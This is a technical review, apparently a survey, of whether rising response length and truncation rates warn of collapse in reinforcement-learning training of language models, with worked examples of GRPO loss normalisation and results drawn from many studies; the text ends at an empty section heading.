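# Response length growth as an early warning of instability in reinforcement learning of language models

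## Reinforcement learning runs, response length and collapse

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself has generated. The model responds to a set of prompts, a grader scores the responses, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Sometimes the grader is a program that, for instance, compares the final number in a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and use it mainly to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

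During reinforcement learning, a language model's responses often get longer, sometimes growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some runs also fail abruptly. Their scores climb for a while, then drop, and further training does not restore them. Response length is easy to monitor because the training software already counts tokens, and several groups have proposed it as a warning sign. Whether it is a good one depends on how a training step handles long responses and on what counts as failure.

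### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model generates several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts for each, or 512 in all, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Response length is the number of tokens the model generates in a rollout, and dashboards usually plot the average over the batch. Engineers set a token limit, at which generation stops even if the response has not reached an answer. The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that hit this limit. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a truncated rollout can earn zero reward even when its reasoning was valid.

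The grader then scores every rollout, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raw scores are a poor guide to what the update should reinforce, because an easy prompt yields plenty of 1s whatever the model writes. The optimiser therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than some baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeekMath paper, drops that network and compares the $G$ responses to one prompt with each other:

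$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

The weights now move along the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

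$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its length, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the $t$-th token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one token more probable, and the advantage sets the sign and strength of the update. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token is part of a decisive algebra step or needless repetition.

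There is a complication. R1-Zero's trainers generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so by the last of these updates the weights were no longer the ones that had produced the text. GRPO corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho$, the probability of a token under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated it. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a GRPO objective that can be written in two parts. Each token $t$ of response $i$ first gets a score:

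$$s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The objective then averages the scores over the tokens of each response, and those averages over the $G$ responses:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{s_{i,1}+s_{i,2}+\dots+s_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}\right]$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change the model's probabilities by a large amount in one update. With $\varepsilon$ at the common value of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with a positive advantage is 20 per cent above its value at sampling time. The $\beta$ term penalises drift from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. Many reasoning runs omit this term. Dividing by $|y_i|$ makes this a sample-level loss, in which each response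 has the same total weight regardless of its length. DAPO uses a token-level loss, in which every token has equal weight and long responses therefore count for more in total.

The gradient norm is the size of the gradient, recorded before any cap on it. Part of the gradient reflects the true objective, and the rest is gradient noise, which comes from sampling only a few hundred rollouts and from numerical error. One numerical error is specific to this kind of training. Generation and weight updates usually run on different programs, which do their arithmetic in a different order and so give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens under the same weights. Engineers call this difference training-inference mismatch.

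### Collapse and its onset

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, includes a post-mortem of a failed run that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on a pool of 449 tasks. Over 29 logged steps, the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and the reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Because the held-out reward also fell, a fault in the training metric alone cannot explain the collapse. Towards the end, nearly every group contained only incorrect rollouts, so the advantages were vanishing, while the KL penalty had grown to 150 times its initial level and dominated the update. Such runs rarely recover because they have no correct rollouts left to reinforce.

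Metrics other than response length can also change when a run collapses. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows a small Gemma 4 model whose accuracy and reward for correct formatting dropped to zero while the loss and the gradient spiked. The experimenters reran the training with the same seeds, and it did not collapse. This variability makes warning signals hard to test. A run that triggers a warning but does not collapse may still have been at risk, and a run that survives after an engineer intervenes may have survived anyway.

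Definitions of collapse are mostly similar. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe sharp declines in training reward and validation accuracy, and they use a sudden rise in response length as a warning sign. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) require an abrupt and severe drop in training reward and use validation accuracy to corroborate it. Adding permanence gives a good working definition, in which collapse is a sharp fall in training reward and held-out accuracy from which the run does not recover without intervention.

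The onset of collapse is harder to date. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent as the onset. This is easy to compute and suits the paper's purpose of ranking models by how long they last, but that step marks the end of the fall. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a run with at least three possible onsets. From about step 60, the model gave steadily less probability to correct responses while the reward still rose. Later the reward began to slip, and then, around step 120, the probability of correct responses started to drop steeply and the gradient began to explode.

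The onset of collapse is best placed at the first step of the lasting fall in training reward, smoothed over a few steps, provided that the next held-out evaluation also falls. Lead time is then the number of steps from the warning to that onset. The choice of onset can determine whether a warning counts as early or late. In the *LEGO-RL* run, agreement between the generation and training software fell below 0.95 at step 21, which the report counts as eight steps before the engineers stopped the run. But the same analysis puts the end of learning at step 17, four steps before the signal.

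Lead times also depend on how researchers count steps and record collapses. *DeepSeek-R1* counts every weight update as a step, whereas DAPO's trainers made 16 updates in each rollout step, so "a hundred steps' notice" can mean very different amounts of training. A run counts as stable if it had not collapsed by the time it ended. Song and colleagues had Llama runs that collapsed at update 320, which would have been recorded as stable if they had ended at update 300. They also observed that unstable runs can improve in both training and validation reward before losing the gains. Their study could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh of the weights used for generation, which happened every 32 updates in some runs. That is too coarse to test a warning that gives ten steps' notice.

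The word "collapse" also has narrower uses. The failure catalogue *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists entropy collapse, where entropy (the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities) falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the rollouts become identical. It also lists advantage collapse, where the rollouts in each group are all right or all wrong and the gradient norm crashes. Either can end in a plateau, where scores stop rising but hold. A plateau wastes compute, but the model keeps what it has learned. Telling a plateau from a collapse requires held-out data, because *DAPO* reports that the final training reward often has little to do with validation accuracy.

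Responses can also become more verbose without training becoming unstable. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model directly for longer responses. Average length grew substantially, while benchmark accuracy stayed roughly level. The extra tokens were wasted, but training did not break down, and an alarm based on length alone could still have gone off.

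### How length became something to watch

The idea of monitoring response length is older than reasoning models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences replaces the checking program. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. The researchers therefore proposed monitoring response length, KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model. They called these metrics "more informative of the training stability" than reward or loss. Their failed model gave uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity.

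This is a precedent for the modern claim but not much evidence for it. The reward rose in that failure because the model had drifted into patterns that the reward model overrated, so the run would not count as a collapse under the definition above. Length also changed in much the same way early in training under every variant of PPO that Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones, and they suspected that a bias in the reward model was the cause. They did not give a threshold or a lead time. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports a similar drift on one of its three datasets, where PPO raised the reward but produced a model that tended to write without stopping.

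*DeepSeek-R1* interprets rising response length as growth in "thinking time", a sign of progress rather than instability. R1-Zero was trained from a base model without worked examples of reasoning, and was rewarded only for correct answers and correct format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its average response length rose too. Others soon treated this growth in length as a result worth reproducing. *DeepMath-103K* (2025), for example, presents longer responses and more frequent reasoning behaviours in its own model as a sign that it had reproduced R1-Zero's "aha moment", when that model began to write "wait" and re-examine its work.

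Part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from a change of settings. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and length and performance both jumped. Length and accuracy rose together over the course of training, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that R1-Zero's incorrect responses were notably longer on average than its correct ones, partly because hard questions tend to produce both long attempts and wrong answers.

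*DAPO* (2025) calls response length "closely related to training stability and performance", because longer responses leave room for more complex reasoning to appear and for training to reinforce it. It adds that length can stagnate or even fall for considerable periods, and that the team uses length together with validation accuracy to judge whether an experiment is deteriorating. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise calls length an indicator of "training stability and model capability". In its own run, length rose, dipped, recovered and levelled off, which the paper interprets as the model refining its method. These remarks deserve some weight because they reflect the practice of people who run large experiments. But they come from overlapping ByteDance teams that trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems, and neither paper tests whether length can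 forecast a failure.

*DAPO* presents length growth as giving the model room to explore, but it also describes an "unhealthy increase" in length, which it attributes to a sample-level loss that penalises long stretches of gibberish too weakly. The sources conflict most sharply on length surges, in which average length rises by a factor of about two or more within a few dozen steps. Zhang and colleagues treat a surge as a reliable early warning, while R1-Zero's sudden jump at step 8,200 came with better performance. An engineer who sees average length double overnight therefore cannot tell from the length curve alone whether to lower the learning rate or let the run continue.

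## Measuring response length and truncation

A rise in average response length can mean that the model now writes more on every prompt, or that a minority of responses no longer end properly. Suppose 95 per cent of the responses in a batch take 800 tokens and the other 5 per cent take 16,000, for an average of 1,560. If the share of 16,000-token responses grows to 15 per cent, the average rises to 3,080, almost the same as if every response had doubled in length, even though the typical response still takes 800 tokens.

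In real batches, most responses are fairly short and a few are very long. *RollPacker* (2025), a paper on faster rollouts, profiled Qwen2.5-14B with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The 75th percentile of response length was between 755 and 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest responses reached the limit. *APRIL* (2025) found the same pattern in three datasets without training the model, so a long tail is not in itself a sign of trouble. Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and measured verbosity as the number of tokens after the boxed final answer. This is a simple way to separate rambling from working, but it only applies to responses that contain an answer. Wu traced most of the model's verbosity to a small share of extremely long responses. Test scores stopped improving before step 30 of 93, but these responses kept getting rarer after that.

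A rising median means that responses are getting longer in general, while a rise in only the 99th percentile means that a few long responses are getting longer. In a batch of 512 rollouts, the 99th percentile depends on about five responses, so it needs smoothing over several steps. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool, lists the mean, minimum and maximum length among its logged metrics but no median or percentiles, so engineers may have to compute these from stored lengths. The maximum is of little use because it reaches the token limit as soon as a single response does.

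Zhang and colleagues propose the plain average of response length in each batch as the warning signal. In both of their models, this average rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The average alone cannot show whether most responses tripled in length or a minority became much longer.

### Correct and incorrect responses

Average length also depends on how often the model is right, because incorrect responses tend to be longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern on six mathematics benchmarks, and it was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained on worked examples. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but incorrect responses also tended to be longer among those that finished.

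Rising accuracy can hide growth in the length of incorrect responses. Suppose correct responses average 1,500 tokens and incorrect ones 3,000. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the overall average falls from 2,400 to 2,100, although neither kind of response has changed in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) measured the two groups separately in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Correct responses stayed at about the same length, while incorrect ones grew enough to raise the overall average even as they became fewer. An engineer who saw only the average might have attributed the rise to longer and better reasoning, for which the paper found no evidence.

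Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, reduce the split to a single number, the length bias:

$$b = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{L}_{\text{incorrect}}}{\bar{L}_{\text{all}}}$$

Each $\bar{L}$ is a mean length in tokens. A negative value means that incorrect responses are longer. In the example above, $b$ is −0.63 at 40 per cent accuracy and −0.71 at 60 per cent. This difference comes from the overall mean in the denominator, so the dashboard should also show the mean lengths of correct and incorrect responses. Truncated responses usually count as incorrect, which makes $b$ more negative. Recalculating $b$ on finished responses alone shows how much of the gap comes from the token limit.

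Nohara and colleagues found a large negative length bias in unstable runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base that used a sample-level loss. Training with the same loss was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning. The models differed from the start in how much length varied between responses to the same prompt. Over the first ten steps of runs with a token-level loss, the standard deviation of length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen3 model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model. Variation between prompts was similar for both. This statistic takes negligible compute and is available before any surge in length, but two models are too few to set a threshold.

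### A fixed set of prompts

Average response length can change because of how the training data is selected or grouped, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a scheduler that saves computing time by grouping rollouts of similar length. Its batches repeat a pattern of short, short and long, so the batch average rises and falls with the schedule. Filtering out easy prompts can raise the average more gradually, because harder prompts usually draw longer responses. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped every prompt that the model had solved at least 90 per cent of the time.

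Sampling responses to the same prompts, with the same settings, at regular intervals avoids this problem. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each every 100 steps. That is often enough to track accuracy, but a length surge can begin and end between two measurements. In *DLER*, a study of how to train models to reason briefly, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) evaluated their models every 10 steps. Sampling four responses to each of 100 prompts every 10 steps adds about 8 per cent to the number of rollouts in a run that generates 512 per step. If the token limit for these samples is higher than the training limit, they also reveal growth that the training limit hides.

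Researchers also have to log length before any filter discards responses. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that samples 16 responses to a prompt and trains only on the shortest eight. Their software averaged the lengths after discarding the longer half, and this alone made the method's responses look shorter than the baseline's early in training.

### What the token limit hides

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats the length of a truncated response as right-censored. The recorded length equals the limit, and the true length is known only to be greater. Survival times are censored in the same way for patients who are still alive when a clinical trial ends.

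To see the effect on a length curve, take ten responses that would need 600, 800, 1,100, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800, 2,200, 2,800, 3,500 and 4,500 tokens to finish, and a token limit of 4,000. Then let every length double, three times in a row:

| True average | Recorded average | Average of finished responses | Recorded median | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,950 | 1,722 | 1,650 | 10% |
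| 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,333 | 3,300 | 40% |
| 8,000 | 3,760 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | none finished | 4,000 | 100% |

Each time the true lengths double, the recorded average rises by less: 54 per cent, then 25, then 6. It appears to level off even as the truncation rate climbs from 10 to 100 per cent. An alarm set to go off when the recorded average doubles would not do so until the true lengths had grown fivefold.

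Unlike the overall average, the median measures the first doubling exactly, because fewer than half of the responses have reached the limit. Any percentile is accurate as long as it lies below the limit, so the 90th percentile stops being informative once a tenth of the responses are truncated. The average of finished responses, which Hugging Face also logs, understates growth even more than the overall average because it leaves out the longest responses. Jiang and colleagues point to the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for censored data, as a way to estimate generation lengths. It helps when responses had different limits, but when they all had the same limit, it gives the same percentiles as a simple count and cannot show anything beyond that limit.

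*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as truncated if it reaches the length limit without producing the end-of-text token, which avoids miscounting a response that ends exactly at the limit. Truncation metrics have confusing names. The documentation of the training library verl (2025) uses `clip_ratio` for the truncation rate and almost the same name for the settings that clip importance ratios. Hugging Face logs truncation as `clipped_ratio` and uses `clip_ratio` only for the clipping of importance ratios.

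The truncation rate also doesn't distinguish responses that needed more room from responses that would never have ended. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three finished models with a limit of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 reached the limit, and in 25 of those the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition, in four cases of a single token. When Nohara and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in evaluations of their trained models, the truncation rate hardly changed. Both results come from evaluation. During training, where limits are often much lower, many truncated responses may be sound but unfinished. Reading a few dozen of them, or checking their endings for repetition, usually shows which kind a run is producing.

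### Truncation rates in stable and unstable runs

Khatri and colleagues provide the fullest record of truncation and stability. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and allowed about 14,000 tokens per response. Their standard batch had 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts.

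| Run | Truncation rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipes, 8B model, batch 768 | 10–15% | Typically destabilised, with no recovery unless engineers intervened |
| ScaleRL, 8B model, batch 768 | Below 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, 8B model, batch 2,048 | Slightly higher, at times near 7% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, batch 768, 34,000-token limit | Brief peak near 4%, then below 2% | Stable |
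| ScaleRL, Llama-4 Scout (a larger model) | Below 2% throughout, and below 1% for over 90% of steps | Stable |

Among the unstable runs, the baseline failed after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as truncation passed 10 per cent, and a GRPO run failed after about 6,000. Khatri and colleagues conclude that high truncation rates are "a reliable warning signal of instability".

The evidence linking truncation to instability is a correlation. The experimenters observed the truncation rates but did not set them, and the stable runs also differed from the unstable ones in their loss function, numerical precision and handling of stale rollouts. Some changes unrelated to length delayed the instability. One variant stayed stable for about 6,000 GPU-hours with higher precision in the model's final layer, and another for about 7,000 with a different loss. Truncation could therefore be a cause of the instability,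 a symptom of it, or both. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the experimenters also replaced ScaleRL's method of controlling length, which interrupts long reasoning and tells the model to answer, with a penalty on long responses. Performance did not improve, but this test compares two ways of limiting length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a higher truncation rate.

The interruptions also affect how well the thresholds apply to other runs. Each one comes at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and tells the model to stop, and a response that then answers promptly is not truncated. The truncation rate in these runs therefore includes only responses that overran despite that instruction. The same model would probably have a higher rate without interruptions, so 10 per cent in an ordinary run may be less alarming than it was here.

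Khatri and colleagues attribute the instability to truncated responses reducing the effective batch size. This fits the run with a batch of 2,048, which remained stable despite losing 7 per cent of its responses. A smaller batch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing 15 per cent of 768 rollouts still leaves 653, and ScaleRL also trained predictably with a batch of 512. However, truncation mostly removes responses to hard prompts, so the batch loses more variety than it would if the same number were removed at random.

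A truncation rate of 10 per cent has become something of a conventional threshold. According to verl, a rate above 0.1 often means the limit is too low, and Nohara and colleagues chose their limit so that fewer than 10 per cent of rollouts exceeded it at the start. Whether the rate rises or falls matters at least as much as its level. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of only 3,072 tokens, which truncated about a tenth of responses at the start. The rate did not rise later, and the model improved. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about 40 per cent of responses truncated under an 8,000-token limit. The rate fell steeply within 100 steps, and training went well. A high rate at step 0 mostly reflects the choice of limit, but if the rate starts low and then climbs, the model has changed.

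A falling truncation rate does not rule out collapse either. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, truncation on validation problems fell while Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose, but the model collapsed as training continued. That run used a reward that needs no answer key, and such rewards may fail in ways that RLVR does not.

### How truncation can do harm by itself

Training can penalise sound reasoning because truncated responses score zero. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt would be correct if they finished, and so would not affect the update. If the length limit cuts off six of them, the mean reward falls to 0.625. The ten finished responses get an advantage of +0.77 each, and the six truncated ones get −1.29. The update then pushes the model away from six lines of reasoning that were correct but too long for the limit.

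To measure the effect of truncation on a larger scale, Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses from DeepSeek-R1-7B to each of 512 questions before any training, and calculated the variance of the advantages under four token limits. It was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, 0.30 with 12,000, 0.32 with 8,000 and 0.40 with 4,000. Most of the increase comes at the tightest limit, which suggests that mild truncation adds little noise. Tight limits also leave some prompts with no signal. Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero for nearly half of the prompts, mainly because they were all too long.

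Under these conditions, GRPO's accuracy on AIME problems kept falling as its responses got shorter. Liu and colleagues then divided the advantages by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch instead of over each prompt's own group. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 per cent above GRPO's at a similar response length. The experiment shows that the normalisation method affects how much damage truncation does. However, training did not collapse, and Liu and colleagues deliberately set the limit far below the model's usual response length. The result is therefore stronger evidence about tight limits than about runs whose responses gradually grow towards a generous limit.

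Truncation also gives the optimiser two ways to raise the reward. He and colleagues write the objective as a product:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(x)\,\bar{r}(x)\,\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a response to prompt $x$ finishes within the limit, and $\bar{r}(x)$ is the accuracy of the responses that do. Training can raise the expected reward by making finished responses more accurate or by making more responses finish. For example, if the share of finished responses to a prompt rises from 60 to 90 per cent while their accuracy drops from 70 to 60 per cent, the expected reward still rises from 0.42 to 0.54.

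Something similar happened in the first 100 steps of their run with the 8,000-token limit. Training accuracy rose because fewer responses were truncated, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and then recovered slightly. The fall may overstate how much the model got worse because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a change in the share of responses that finish also changes which responses are being measured. Responses to hard questions that used to hit the limit now finish, and many are wrong, which lowers this accuracy even if the model has got no worse at any question.

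Masking truncated responses keeps them from influencing the update, but it can also make truncation more common. He et al. tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by leaving truncated responses out of the group average and setting their advantages to zero. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but the truncation rate climbed steadily and total training accuracy fell, since the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the length limit. When evaluated with a 32,000-token limit, where truncation is rare, the model was no more accurate than one trained with the ordinary zero reward. They kept the zero reward, which had also made responses much shorter without lowering accuracy at the longer limit. In a run that masks truncated responses, a rising truncation rate may therefore come from the mask, and accuracy among finished responses can rise while the model answers fewer questions correctly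 overall.

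## Causes of growth in the loss function

Responses can get longer during training even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Each response has a single advantage but hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the loss function determines how much weight each token receives. Sample-level and token-level losses weight tokens differently, and researchers have blamed each for uncontrolled length growth.

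### How the two losses weight long responses

For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, both objectives start from the same sum for each response:

$$S_i = A_i\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,|y_i|}\right)$$

They differ in what they divide it by:

$$J_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|y_i|}$$

$$J_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}S_i$$

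The loss is the objective with its sign reversed. The sample-level version divides by each response's length $|y_i|$, and the token-level version divides by $N$, which is the same for every response. Some implementations set $N$ to the total number of tokens, and others to a constant such as the token limit.

Take four responses to one prompt: two wrong ones of 500 and 2,000 tokens, and two correct ones of the same lengths. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the wrong responses have an advantage of −1 and the correct ones +1. With $N$ = 5,000, the weights are:

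| Response | Sample-level, per 1,000 tokens | Sample-level, total | Token-level, per 1,000 tokens | Token-level, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Correct, 500 tokens | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

When one of two wrong responses is four times as long as the other, the sample-level loss gives both the same total penalty, so each token of the longer response receives a quarter as much as each token of the shorter one. The token-level loss penalizes every token equally, so the longer response receives four times the total penalty. For two correct responses with the same length ratio, the sample-level loss reinforces each token of the shorter one four times as strongly, while the token-level loss gives the longer one four times the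 total reinforcement.

The effect on length is easiest to see at the end-of-text token, which appears exactly once in every finished response. The sample-level loss weights this token four times as heavily in a 500-token response as in a 2,000-token one. It therefore discourages early stopping more than late stopping when the answer is wrong, and reinforces early stopping more when the answer is correct. The token-level loss gives the end-of-text token the same weight at any response length.

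### Two experiments with opposite results

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes the growth in response length to dividing the loss by response length. According to the paper, long wrong responses receive a smaller penalty per token, so training shifts the model towards them. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

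The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. At first, length rose with reward in both runs. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO. The difference in length was similar for a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining. These results are consistent with *DAPO*'s criticism of the sample-level loss.

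In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token, by reinforcement learning from a base model without human-written examples of reasoning. The base model wrote short responses, so they used a token-level loss in the first stage to lengthen them, and raised the token limit from 4,000 to 64,000 in steps. They then fine-tuned the base model on shortened correct responses from the first stage. For the next stage of reinforcement learning, they switched to a sample-level loss because they expected a token-level loss to make length grow without bound.

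Tang and colleagues compared the losses on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. Response length grew substantially with the token-level loss and stayed flat with the sample-level loss. This test is cleaner than the Dr. GRPO comparison because only the normalisation changed. But it covers a single base model in the first stage of training, and they did not do a matching run of the trillion-parameter model with the other loss.

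Under a token-level loss, longer correct responses accumulate a stronger training signal, and longer wrong responses accumulate a stronger penalty in the same way, as the table shows. The first effect has been proposed as the cause of the growth, but it can explain the growth only if a further condition holds, such as long responses being correct more often than short ones.

Tang and colleagues also report what they call length inertia, in which responses to simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt kept getting longer during training. They take this as proof that the model adds tokens regardless of what a question requires. However, as the model improves, the questions it gets right at the first attempt probably come to include harder ones. Tracking a fixed set of easy questions would have ruled this out.

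### Conditions that could reconcile them

A simplified calculation shows that either loss can lengthen responses, depending on how length relates to correctness. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the weight on each token is also the weight on the log-probability of the whole response. Imagine a model that could adjust the probability of each response separately, in proportion to this weight. Its average length would then change in proportion to the covariance between length and weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, this gives:

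$$\Delta \bar{L}_{\text{sample}} \propto \overline{\left(1/L\right)}_{\text{wrong}} - \overline{\left(1/L\right)}_{\text{correct}}$$

$$\Delta \bar{L}_{\text{token}} \propto \bar{L}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{L}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Under a token-level loss, length grows if the correct responses to a prompt are longer on average than the wrong ones. Under a sample-level loss, growth depends on the average of $1/L$ over responses to the same prompt, where $L$ is the length of a response. This average depends mostly on the shortest responses, so a few very short wrong answers can make length grow even if most wrong answers are long.

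The table below applies these formulas to groups with two correct and two wrong responses.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Sample-level loss | Token-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 2,000 tokens | 500 and 2,000 tokens | No change | No change |
| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 and 2,000 tokens | Longer | Shorter |
| 500 and 2,000 tokens | 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | Shorter | Longer |

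In the second row, the losses differ in the direction that the Dr. GRPO experiment found, and in the third row, they differ in the direction that Ring-Zero found. So both results could be right if wrong answers varied more in length in one experiment and correct answers varied more in the other. This is a conjecture, because neither experiment varied the relation between length and correctness. A real network also cannot adjust each response separately, because the same weights produce all of them, and an update can raise the probability of responses that were not in the batch.

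The same calculation predicts that a sample-level loss makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, provided that lengths vary within each group. It predicts that a token-level loss changes neither, so the overall average changes only because correct answers become more common. A sample-level loss lengthens wrong answers more when their lengths are more spread out. If the lengths follow a log-normal distribution, this effect is proportional to the square of the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. Based on the ratios that Nohara and colleagues measured, the effect would be about six times as strong in the model that became unstable with a sample-level loss as in the one that stayed stable.

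Accuracy is another possible cause. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sample-level loss shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low, because either correct or wrong responses dominate the update. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group. With 4 correct responses out of 16, the combined advantage is 4 × 1.73 for the correct ones and 12 × −0.58 for the wrong ones, or about 6.9 in magnitude for each. Accuracy alone therefore affects how strongly the loss changes response length, but not whether responses grow or shrink.

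Accuracy would matter more if the loss weighted every response equally, regardless of how many others in its group were correct. *RL in Name Only?* tested such a loss, with a constant weight of 0.5 for both correct and wrong responses, so wrong responses dominate the loss whenever the model is usually wrong.

Even with balanced advantages, the effects on length may become unbalanced over a long run. Correct answers can only shrink until they leave out necessary steps, while wrong answers can grow up to the token limit. This could explain why GRPO's responses kept lengthening in the Dr. GRPO experiment after the reward gains slowed.

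The experiments also handled clipping differently. Standard GRPO leaves clipped tokens out of the update, whereas Tang and colleagues capped the importance ratio at 5 but let every token contribute. None of these papers tested whether this difference changes how either loss affects length.

The most serious complication is that Dr. GRPO removed two divisions at once, one by response length and one by the standard deviation. If removing the division by the standard deviation caused most of the effect on length, the result would provide little evidence about dividing by response length, and the conflict with Ring-Zero would largely disappear. Settling this would require training four versions of the same run, with and without each division. None of these papers did so, but an experiment on an arithmetic puzzle shows that dividing by the standard deviation can lengthen responses.

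### The role of wrong answers

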